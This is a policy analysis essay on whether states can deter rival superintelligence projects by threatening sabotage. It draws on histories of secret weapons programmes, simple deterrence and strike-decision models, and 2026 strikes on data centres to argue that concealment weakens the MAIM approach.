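The builder of a powerful new capability has to decide what its rivals should know. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but keeps it secret. A secret weapon deters nobody, but some weapons stop working once the enemy understands them. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. After a spy ring revealed this, the United States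 took years to recover some of that ability.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that states are more likely to reveal a capability instead of hiding it when the adversary may be unable to respond effectively. States are also more likely to reveal a capability that could be duplicated, because exposure then does less damage.

Under MAIM, a state has strong reason to hide an unfinished superintelligence project, because the project may be the only one of its kind and, on MAIM's own premises, a rival can easily stop it by sabotage. Once the project succeeds and the state no longer fears sabotage, it gains a great deal by revealing what it has. Rivals would therefore learn about the project only after the months when an attack could have worked.

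Secrecy is also a problem for the saboteur. If Beijing has a hidden way into an American data centre, it can deter Washington only by revealing that it has access, and American engineers would then look for the weakness and close it. Washington might not believe a vague claim. Threats of physical strikes don't have this drawback, since everyone knows that missiles exist, but they are much more dangerous to make.

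States can sometimes show an effect while hiding how they achieve it. Green and Long describe how, in the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while feeding Soviet intelligence misleading details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system able to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach more generally. A laboratory could, for example, publish a hard mathematical proof found by its model while keeping the model and its methods secret.

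Holmes also warns that a weapon kept entirely secret may perform badly because nobody has practised with it in realistic conditions. The forum post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists a similar objection for AI: developers may need contact with many customers to train a powerful model. Customer contact would matter less for a system meant only to do AI research, because its developers can test it on their own experiments.

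### The military complex in Beijing

Webster suggests, without direct evidence, that a military complex in Beijing might hide an AI programme. Taiwan News, drawing on the Financial Times, describes the complex as a construction site of 1,500 acres, about six square kilometres, where work probably began in mid-2024. American officials believe its deep excavations will hold bunkers for China's leaders. A former imagery analyst saw several possible underground facilities joined by possible passageways, but said he needed more data to assess them fully.

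Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports that more than 100 cranes were at work and that signs banned drones and photography. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details.

Webster bases his case on the site's suitability for a data centre. It has room to expand, a military purpose that would explain heavy security, and a nearby lake that could cool a data centre and partly mask its heat. He also argues that training is more efficient on one large campus than on several distant ones. Google's experiments with distributed training weaken the efficiency argument, and the others apply equally well to a bunker, since a command centre would need guards, excavation and room to expand even if it held no AI chips.

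Better evidence would be something a data centre needs and a bunker does not, such as a power supply of several hundred megawatts or a purchase of tens of thousands of chips. Webster presents the idea only as a possibility, but officials who repeat a claim like this could start to treat it as fact, especially if China refuses inspections.

### What the record of secret programmes shows

States have hidden large weapons programmes before. The table gives approximate dates from the public record. Intelligence agencies may have known more, or known it earlier, than they have admitted.

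| Programme | Start | Discovery by rivals | Delay | Source of discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 | Soviet Union by 1943; Germany and Japan only in August 1945 | About a year; three years | Soviet agents; for the others, the bombing of Hiroshima | Moscow copied the design and tested a bomb in 1949 |
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973 | Strong suspicion by 1980; inside account in 1989 | 7 years; 16 years | An anthrax outbreak, then a defector | Private Western pressure; Russia admitted the programme in 1992 |
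| Iraq's secret uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | About 9 years | A defector and post-war inspections | Inspectors dismantled it after the Gulf War |
| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 | About 6 years | Satellite images, then photographs from inside | Israel bombed it in September 2007 |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | Public in 2002 | About 2 years | An exiled opposition group's announcement | Inspections, then strikes in June 2025 |
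| Iran's Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | Public in 2009 | About 3 years | Western intelligence, then Iran's own declaration | Inspections, then strikes in June 2025 |

The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked against some observers but not against the Soviet Union. German physicists held in England in August 1945 were astonished by the news of Hiroshima. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had fled Germany for Britain, began passing atomic secrets to Moscow in 1941 and later worked at Los Alamos. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly suspected secret work. Moscow used what it knew to build its own bomb and made no serious attempt to sabotage the American one.

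Biopreparat hid its purpose more than its buildings, operating as a network of nominally civilian institutes, some of which did genuine medical work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible for years. The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

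In Iraq, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited the declared reactors at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre while enrichment research went on in other buildings of the same complex. Iraq was using electromagnetic separation, a method from the 1940s that many Western analysts considered obsolete. Such concealment left the United States with an incomplete target list. The list contained two nuclear sites at the start of the 1991 war, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a study for the US Air Force, but inspectors later found more than twenty.

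Syria hid its reactor in the desert inside a disguised building. Satellites had shown the building, but photographs from inside established that it was a reactor. American intelligence agencies then had high confidence that Syria was building a reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush therefore declined to attack, but Israel bombed the site on much the same evidence.

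In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the IAEA's standard safeguards focused on declared facilities, and that inspectors working under them failed to notice secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The agency learned where to look mainly through tips from national intelligence services, which Baker considers irreplaceable. Stronger safeguards have had no known major failure, but few states have tested them.

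Encouragingly, he also cites a count of seven states without nuclear weapons that sought them while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none acquired any while it remained a member. Secret programmes can fail, or come to light in time, even when inspectors miss them at first. But his record covers only programmes that somebody found or their owners admitted, so the true average delay could be longer than the table suggests.

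Discovery also did not reliably lead to an attack. The Soviet Union knew about the Manhattan Project, and Britain and the United States knew about Biopreparat for years before it ended, yet none of them attacked. Fordow operated for more than a decade after its exposure. Israel did attack Syria's reactor within months of discovering it, but Syria was a much weaker opponent. MAIM needs states to act against nuclear-armed rivals, and the historical record has no case of a state doing so.

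### After the strikes on Iran

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. Although these were among the most closely watched sites in the world, the attackers could not readily tell how far they had set back Iran's programme. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years.

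The uranium was a bigger uncertainty. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60% just before the strikes, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Satellite images from the days before the American attack showed trucks at Fordow, and analysts disagreed about whether the trucks had carried material away. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites but not to the three the United States had bombed, and the agency reported it could no longer account for the stockpile.

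Before the attack, inspectors had known the quantity of uranium almost to the kilogram. The strikes damaged the buildings and ended the inspections that had made the programme visible. A maiming attack on a data centre would carry the same risk. The victim would probably expel any foreign observers and look hard for spies, just when the attacker most needed to know whether a copy of the weights had survived.

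### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq shows the opposite error. In October 2002 an American National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. One important source was an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories and later admitted that he had made them up. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then searched the country, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

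The earlier failure contributed to this one. Analysts who had badly underestimated Iraq before 1991 did not want to do so again, and they tended to read a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Iraq had also lied to inspectors so often that few governments believed its denials when they were largely true. Saddam Hussein made matters worse by leaving some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran, even though he wanted the United States to believe he had none.

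Better access did help. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and in early March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway. Historians still dispute how much the intelligence mattered to leaders who had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam. The case is therefore strong evidence that a false alarm can be used to justify a war, but weak evidence that it can start one on its own.

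### Did the Osirak strike drive Iraq underground?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Defenders of the attack argue that it denied Iraq a source of plutonium and kept Saddam Hussein from having a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes this in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which draws on Iraqi sources. She describes Iraq's nuclear programme before 1981 as drifting, without a firm commitment to build a weapon. In her account the attack persuaded Saddam to commit to building one in secret.

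The reactor was poorly suited to building a secret bomb, because French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have been watching it. Its destruction pushed Iraq towards enrichment, which outsiders failed to detect for about nine years. But Iraq still had no bomb by 1991, and nobody knows what it would have done with a working reactor and a decade to find ways round the inspectors. There is good evidence that Iraq turned to secrecy after the strike, though it remains uncertain whether the strike brought an Iraqi bomb closer or pushed it further away.

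The turn to secrecy is the more important finding for MAIM. A first act of sabotage may succeed because the target is large and well known, but the victim then learns to make its next project smaller and more secret. States that expect repeated attacks will learn to do this even sooner.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Weapons programmes and AI projects both need scarce experts, expensive equipment and money, and both can hide behind a legitimate civilian purpose. Outsiders may see a building for years before they learn what goes on inside. The most useful parts of the record are therefore those about human sources. Agents, defectors or exiles supplied important evidence in most of the cases above, and they could do the same for AI projects.

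Physical evidence is likely to be weaker for AI projects than for nuclear ones. Enriched uranium leaves particles that an inspector can collect with a cotton swab, and a state has few innocent reasons to conceal a reactor. Training a dangerous model leaves no visible mark on the chips. Scher judges that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because only the chips and data centres leave a notable physical trace and the research needs relatively few chips.

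AI companies are much more exposed than Los Alamos was in other ways. They sell to the public, recruit openly and lose staff to competitors. An intelligence agency could learn a lot about a commercial laboratory from its job advertisements and former employees, but it would learn less this way if a government took over the work.

Stolen AI knowledge is also useful sooner than stolen nuclear knowledge was. Fuchs gave Moscow detailed information about the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years and an enormous industrial effort to test one. A state that steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as it has enough chips.

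Time may be the biggest difference. The delays in the table mostly run from two to sixteen years, while a recursion might last months. An agency would have more time if it could find the project while it was still gathering chips and staff. But if the agency took as long to find a secret AI laboratory as the West took to find Iraq's enrichment programme, the laboratory could finish a nine-month recursion more than eight years before the agency found it.

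## Why hidden capacity weakens the threat of sabotage

A government considering a secret bid for superintelligence will ask how likely a rival is to find the project in time, and how much the government itself would lose if that happened. A simple model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the two answers combine.

### A condition for deterrence

Suppose success is worth V to the builder and the project costs C. With probability d, the rival finds the project early enough to attack it. Sabotage then stops the project with probability s, and discovery also brings a penalty P, such as sanctions or attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The project succeeds with probability 1 − ds, so the builder's expected gain is:

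(1 − ds)V − C − dP

Holding back is worth zero in this model. The threat therefore deters a builder that goes by expected gains when the figure is negative, which happens when:

dsV + dP > V − C

Suppose the prize is worth V = 100, the project costs C = 10, and sabotage of a discovered project succeeds with probability s = 0.8. If the rival threatens only denial, P is zero and the condition becomes 80d > 90. The probability of discovery, d, would have to exceed 1.125, which is impossible, so denial alone cannot deter this builder. Even if discovery were certain, the project would keep a one in five chance of winning the prize. That chance is worth 20, twice the project's cost. With a penalty of P = 50, the threat works if d is above about 0.69.

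The table shows how large the penalty must be as the project becomes harder to find.

| Chance of discovery in time (d) | Penalty needed if sabotage works 80% of the time | Penalty needed if it works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 50 |
| 90% | 20 | 60 |
| 69% | 50 | 90 |
| 50% | 100 | 140 |
| 25% | 280 | 320 |
| 10% | 820 | 860 |

If the project has a 50% chance of being discovered, the penalty must be as large as the prize to deter the builder. If the chance is 10%, the penalty must be more than eight times as large as the prize, and how well the sabotage works hardly matters. A state facing a well-hidden project would therefore gain far more from better intelligence than from better weapons.

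Deterrence depends on the builder's own estimate of its chance of hiding the project. If a government believes that chance is 70% when the true figure is 20%, the government will go ahead, and deterrence will have failed even though the rival's intelligence was good.

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis notes that states are often averse to risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter a government even when the project's expected gain is positive. Fear of a rival, however, makes building more attractive. *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs, and then rejects, a case for racing in which the worst outcome for a state is to hold back while its opponent races. Suppose the builder expects to lose 50 if it ends up without superintelligence. The difference between success and failure then rises from 100 to 150, and with a penalty of 50 the threat deters only if d is above 0.82.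 If both sides can hide projects, each is harder to catch and has more reason to fear what the other is hiding.

### The limits of punishment

In the model, the rival can threaten any penalty. In practice, a penalty as large as the gain from lasting world dominance would have to be something close to war. Abecassis expects MAIM would have to rely on broader punishment, because sabotage of the project itself is too weak.

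The builder will also consider whether its rival would carry out the threat. If it puts the chance at only one in four, a threatened penalty of 400 counts as just 100, which is barely enough to deter it when the chance of discovery is 50%. Raising the penalty makes the threat harder to believe, especially when the target has nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear war, and an American government that expected this would give little weight to their threats.

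There is probably a level of concealment beyond which no believable punishment is enough to deter a government. Nobody knows what that level is, because it depends on how much each government thinks superintelligence is worth.

### Finding and hitting enough of the project

Hiding sites also makes sabotage less likely to work after the rival has discovered the project. Suppose a project runs on ten equal sites, and each attack on a site has an independent 80% chance of disabling that site. An attacker that knew about all ten would have only an 11% chance of disabling every one. An attacker that knew about seven would disable 5.6 on average, leaving the project with 44% of its chips. Six months of remaining work would then take almost fourteen, if the surviving sites could keep working together. Newer methods of training across sites make this easier.

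Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a stronger objection to attacking a country's whole AI industry than to stopping one project. The largest American projects still depend on a few enormous sites, and an attacker might need to disable only those. His objection becomes more relevant as a state spreads its capacity across more sites.

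Cyberattacks can reach many sites without a missile, but a cyberweapon that destroys hardware at one site may do nothing at another, because different companies may run the sites with different equipment. Abecassis adds that operators who notice the first failures can protect the remaining machines by switching off the power.

An attacker that can't find a project could attack something the project depends on. Hendrycks and Khoja claim that a powerful state could cut a rival off from top AI chips for months, perhaps years, because the supply is so easy to disrupt. This would hurt a hidden project that needed more chips or spare parts, but one that had stockpiled enough could continue. A blockade meant to slow one laboratory would also hurt every ordinary AI company in the country.

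Sabotage is also difficult if a secret training run uses spare capacity in commercial data centres, because the attacker would have to cut off banks, hospitals and shops that use the same machines.

### How much sabotage has achieved

Abecassis's main historical example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Abecassis says the worm likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected, although he counts the attack as a success.

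Natanz was in some ways an easy target, since it was one known plant with thousands of similar machines. A worm aimed at ten data centres with different owners would probably reach a smaller share of its targets. But Stuxnet may understate what sabotage can do, because its designers wanted it to go unnoticed, which limited how much it could safely break at once. A state trying to stop an intelligence recursion might care much less about secrecy. One case also can't establish a general rate.

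An attack on the training itself sets the project back only by the work done since the last undamaged copy of the model, plus the time engineers need to find and remove the fault. This could be a serious loss if the damage went unnoticed for months, but the project would barely slow down if the engineers caught it within a day.

Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and one based on *AI 2027*, in which participants play governments and AI companies. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. He had not seen a game in which unrestricted espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges that the sample is limited. The result also depends on what the organisers assume an attack can do, so the games are better evidence of how players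 behave than of how much damage sabotage would cause.

### Data centres under attack in 2026

Events in 2026 provided better evidence about physical strikes. On 1 March, during the war that followed American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider.

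AWS divides each of its regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so a region can survive the loss of one zone. The March strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Bahrain lost a second zone in April and went completely offline. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that, six months later, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones, and that it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. But most customers in both regions had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

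Russia and Ukraine then began attacking each other's data centres. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed a Kyiv site belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* that this affected only about one customer in 20, because the company had already reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. On 19 October a Russian ballistic missile hit a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, which said it could not restore the site, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

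The closest case to an attack on AI came in October, when Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex. According to Mint's *Decoded*, the sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will find hard to replace under export restrictions. The largest site, in the Kaluga region, has a design capacity of 63 MW. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) quotes the maker of the drones as saying that they disabled several modules there.

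These attacks show that drones and missiles can disable a large data centre for months or destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja were right that such buildings are vulnerable. But none of the attackers had to find a hidden site, so these cases resemble the top row of the table, where discovery is certain.

A reserve at another site can make it much easier to recover from sabotage. Model weights are easy to copy, so an AI developer could protect its data with good backups, as some AWS customers did. Replacing the computing power is much harder. A hosting company can rent enough spare capacity for its websites fairly cheaply, but a frontier laboratory would need tens of thousands of spare chips. A state with hidden chips would already have such a reserve, and its rival could not tell how large it was.

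All of these attacks took place between states already fighting. Ukraine struck data centres in a nuclear-armed country, but it did so after more than four years of full-scale war, so its strikes are weak evidence of whether Washington or Beijing would do the same in peacetime.

### Judging the damage

After the Yandex strikes, cyber policy researcher Oleg Shakirov said nobody really knew how bad the damage was. He inferred it was considerable because two of the data centres were still switched off, according to mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026). Thousands of businesses and households that relied on Yandex, including people waiting for food deliveries, had noticed delays and failures.

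An attacker would have much less evidence of whether a strike on a secret AI laboratory had worked. The laboratory would have no customers to complain about outages, and it would not publish its losses on a status page as AWS did. Satellite images could show a burnt roof but not how many chips survived under it, or whether a second site had taken over the work. The attacker might have to rely on the same spies who had found the project, if they were still in place. Inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes of June 2025, and copies of a model would be even harder to trace.

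An attacker can also be wrong about what a building contains. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there. AWS would not comment. Tom's Hardware quotes an American Air Force contractor who said sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, although the strikes may have affected some contractors' data. If he is right, Iran hit a commercial building and left most of its intended target untouched.

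This uncertainty weakens the threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can't credibly threaten a maiming attack if it lacks confidence that the attack will work. A leader has good reason to hesitate before risking a war for an unknown amount of damage, and the builder knows this.

### Is delay enough?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a more basic objection to MAIM, one that Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked. Since the loss is essentially the same, the state might as well defy the threat.

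The model gives the same result when the penalty is zero. A builder that holds back ends with 0, and one stopped by sabotage loses the 10 it spent on the project, so only that loss weighs against the chance of winning 100. The objection is weaker against MAIM's actual red line, because a state that avoids an intelligence recursion could keep its ordinary AI industry, while a state that starts one might lose both the project and that industry. Compliance is worth much more than defiance if the threat covers the ordinary industry too.

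Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival from racing. Rising levels of sabotage would show the rival how seriously others took its project, and threats tied to the recursion would push it towards less dangerous methods. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that a state would press on at all costs if it expected such a strong response.

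Delay can be valuable. If the builder leads by six months, the attack on seven of its ten sites, which set it back nearly eight months, would erase that lead. But the builder can sabotage its rival in return, and if both sides lose eight months, the gap stays the same. The world would still gain eight months to work on safety, unless one side had a hidden project that the other's sabotage didn't reach.

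The argument about protection is less convincing, because the builder can spend the money on hiding its project. Suppose the builder faces a penalty of 50 and a 70% chance of discovery. Its expected gain is −1, so the threat barely deters it. Spending another 20 on concealment triples the project's cost to 30 but reduces the chance of discovery to 40%. The expected gain rises to 18, so the builder goes ahead. The threat did make the project more expensive, as Hendrycks and Khoja predict, but it also gave the builder a reason to buy concealment, which left the threat too weak to deter it.

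Attacks can lead governments to harden their data centres. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE was considering building them underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat such hardening, combined with a refusal to negotiate, as proof of hostile intent. Rivals can respond this way to protection they can see, such as a bunker, but not to a hidden site they don't know about.

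Some analysts at RAND, the American research organisation, would welcome the loss of the sabotage threat. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to cripple it with a first strike. He thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour making the AI industry resilient, to deter conflict and keep American progress going.

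His alternative is based on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no single advance lets one state dominate the rest. A rival's hidden laboratory would then be a tolerable risk. But if AI that speeds up its own development can turn a lead of months into a decisive one, concealment would protect the project that other states most need to stop.

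## When a state would strike on uncertain evidence

A government that suspects its rival of a secret bid for superintelligence will rarely have proof. Its evidence may be one agent's report, an odd purchase of chips, or news that a laboratory has stopped publishing. The government then has to weigh the risk of letting the project succeed against the risk that an attack would start a war over a project that doesn't exist.

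### The strike rule

Let p be the probability the government assigns to the dangerous project being real. If the government attacks, it suffers harm K from retaliation and diplomatic damage, whether or not its suspicion was right. If the project is real, the attack stops it with probability e. L is what the government loses if the rival succeeds.

A government that waits expects to lose pL. One that strikes expects to lose K, plus p(1 − e)L for the chance that the project is real and survives the attack. Striking is the smaller loss when:

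K + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to:

p > K/(eL)

Suppose, for illustration, that K = 10, e = 0.5 and L = 100. The threshold is then 20%, so a government that goes by expected losses might attack a project it thought was probably harmless. If K were 50 or more, the threshold would be at least 100%, and the government would not attack even with proof. Many doubts about MAIM amount to a belief that K is that high between nuclear powers. K is much lower for covert sabotage. With K = 1 and e = 0.2, the threshold is only 5%, so states will probably use the lowest rungs of the escalation ladder on the weakest evidence.

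The size of L is also in dispute. If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence, losing the race would be less harmful than MAIM assumes. But Karl Mueller points out in the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain total dominance will set L very high and strike on very weak evidence.

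### How much an alarm proves

An agency's warning is only as good as its record of catching real projects and not raising false alarms. Imagine 1,000 situations in which a government might suspect its rival, and suppose that 50 of them (5%) involve a real project. The agency detects 80% of real projects and raises a false alarm in 10% of the harmless cases. It therefore sounds 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is correct:

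(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

This is above the 20% threshold, so the government strikes, even though seven alarms in ten are false. If the agency reports nothing, the chance of a real project falls to 1.2%.

Now suppose the rival learns to hide its projects and detection falls to 40%. An alarm is correct only 17% of the time, so the government no longer strikes. But the absence of an alarm is less reassuring than before, because there is still a 3.4% chance that a project exists.

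The government may notice that the rival is hiding something. If this leads it to raise its initial estimate from 5% to 10%, an alarm is correct 31% of the time and the government would again choose to strike.

| Situation | Chance of a project after an alarm | Chance after silence | Mistaken attacks per 1,000 cases | Real projects not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% detection, 5% initial estimate | 30% | 1.2% | 95 | 10 |
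| 40% detection, 5% initial estimate | 17% | 3.4% | 0 | 50 |
| 40% detection, 10% initial estimate | 31% | 6.9% | 90 | 60 |

The last row assumes the government's higher estimate is correct. It has slightly fewer mistaken attacks than the first row, so in this example the extra suspicion brings back the attacks that concealment had prevented but does not raise the number above its original level.

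### When concealment causes mistaken strikes

A lower detection rate always means that an agency misses more real projects. Its effect on mistaken strikes depends on how suspicious the government was before any report arrived. The next table keeps the 20% threshold and the 10% false-alarm rate.

| Initial estimate | Response with 80% detection | Response with 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Never strikes | Never strikes |
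| 3% to 6% | Strikes on an alarm | Never strikes |
| 6% to 27% | Strikes on an alarm | Strikes on an alarm |
| 27% to 53% | Strikes on an alarm | Strikes with or without an alarm |
| Above 53% | Strikes with or without an alarm | Strikes with or without an alarm |

Concealment is most dangerous when a government's initial estimate is between 27% and 53%. If a government starts at 30% and has good intelligence, finding no evidence lowers its estimate to 9%, and it holds back. If its intelligence is poor, finding no evidence lowers the estimate only to 22%, so it attacks anyway. In 1,000 such cases, poor intelligence would raise the number of mistaken attacks from 70 to 700.

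A government that starts from a low estimate becomes more likely to attack by mistake only if something else changes too. The rival's secrecy might make the government more suspicious. For example, a government that starts at 2% would ignore an alarm even from a good agency, but if it discovers a pattern of concealment and raises its estimate to 10%, it would strike on an alarm from a poor one. The agency might also raise more false alarms because it is afraid of missing something, as American analysts were before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

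Hidden projects are also harder to hit, which makes a government less willing to strike. If concealment cuts the chance of success from 50% to 25%, the threshold for striking doubles to 40%, and the 31% in the earlier example falls below it. An attack would be even harder to aim without an alarm.

Very high stakes have the opposite effect. If the loss L is 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 2%. If a good agency reported nothing, the government that started at 5% would lower its estimate to 1.2% and hold back. If a poor agency reported nothing, the estimate would fall only to 3.4%, and the government would strike. Under MAIM's premise that a state could lose nearly everything, concealment is therefore more likely to cause a mistaken attack, unless the cost of war is just as extreme.

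### Waiting for a second report

Under the rule so far, a state must either strike now or never strike. In his AI Frontiers article, Arnold describes a fearful state that could also wait for clearer information, at the risk that its rival finishes first.

Waiting for a second report can prevent most mistaken attacks. Suppose that in the original example with 80% detection, the government waits after the first alarm and attacks only if a second report of the same quality is also an alarm. Mistaken attacks fall from 95 per 1,000 cases to about 10, while the number of real projects that escape attack rises from 10 to 18. With the same costs as before, waiting is the better choice unless a real project has more than about a 42% chance of finishing before the second report arrives.

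The calculation assumes that the second report is independent of the first. Two reports that rely on the same defector are hardly better than one. A short recursion might also leave no time for a second report.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one state that can invest in nuclear weapons and another that imperfectly observes its efforts. Without an agreement, the observer waits and attacks only when success seems imminent. Much then depends on when the programme happens to make progress and when the observer happens to find out.

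In an earlier version of the model, from Coe (2012), *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, the programme passes through an early and a late stage. The observer may attack because it has learned that the programme has reached the late stage, or it may attack without any hard intelligence because it has become too suspicious to keep waiting.

A simple calculation shows how a state could start a war without having detected anything. Suppose an early-stage programme has a 20% chance each year of reaching the late stage. The calculation ignores false alarms and the chance that the programme finishes. If the observer has an 80% chance each year of detecting a late-stage programme, then as long as it detects nothing, its estimate of the probability that the programme is in the late stage never rises above about 6%, because it would probably have detected a late-stage programme by then. If the chance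 of detection is 40%, the estimate reaches 13% after one year without a detection and 21% after two. An observer that attacks once its estimate reaches 20% would therefore attack in the second year, despite having detected nothing.

A faster programme is harder to tolerate. If the yearly chance of reaching the late stage is 50%, suspicion passes 20% in the second year even with 80% detection. This is a bad sign for MAIM because AI could progress much faster than a nuclear programme.

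Bas and Coe report that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explain the character and outcome of most historical confrontations between a state seeking nuclear weapons and a potential attacker. That gives their model some support, though there have been few such confrontations. They also find that slowing a programme or improving monitoring may encourage a state to seek the weapon. A possible reason is that, in the earlier version of the model, an observer that trusts its intelligence is more patient, which gives the programme more time. Under MAIM, a state that used a cyberattack to delay a rival's project by six months might likewise relax while the rival finished it in secret.

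### Why a bargain may fail

War destroys things both sides value, so rivals should normally be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting would. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would suffer 10 in damage either way, so each expects to gain 40 from fighting. Both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 40.

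Fearon offered three possible explanations in 1995 for why states fight anyway, which Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser summarise in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (2017). Some prizes may be impossible to divide, states may have private information about their strength or resolve, or they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both would prefer to war.

Private information can prevent a settlement because a state gains by exaggerating its strength. If one state secretly has an 80% chance of winning, it expects 70 from war and will reject an even split. It can say how strong it is, but a weak state would say the same to get a better offer. Under MAIM, a state often has an incentive to understate its progress instead.

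States can struggle to commit to a peace deal even when both sides know everything. Suppose one state will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war. Its rival expects a payoff of 40 from fighting now and zero from fighting later. The rising state can promise a permanent even split, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. The rival may attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. A state on the way to superintelligence would find it very hard to make a believable promise to share power afterwards.

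Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own decision to invest in its military. If rivals can see that decision perfectly, peace prevails, because a state that expects to be attacked before its investment pays off does not invest, and its rivals then have no need to attack. This is very close to the outcome MAIM is meant to produce.

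Debs and Monteiro find that the result no longer holds when states can hide their investments. A state may then try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this and may strike without conclusive evidence, so a state can suffer a preventive attack even if it has chosen not to build a weapon.

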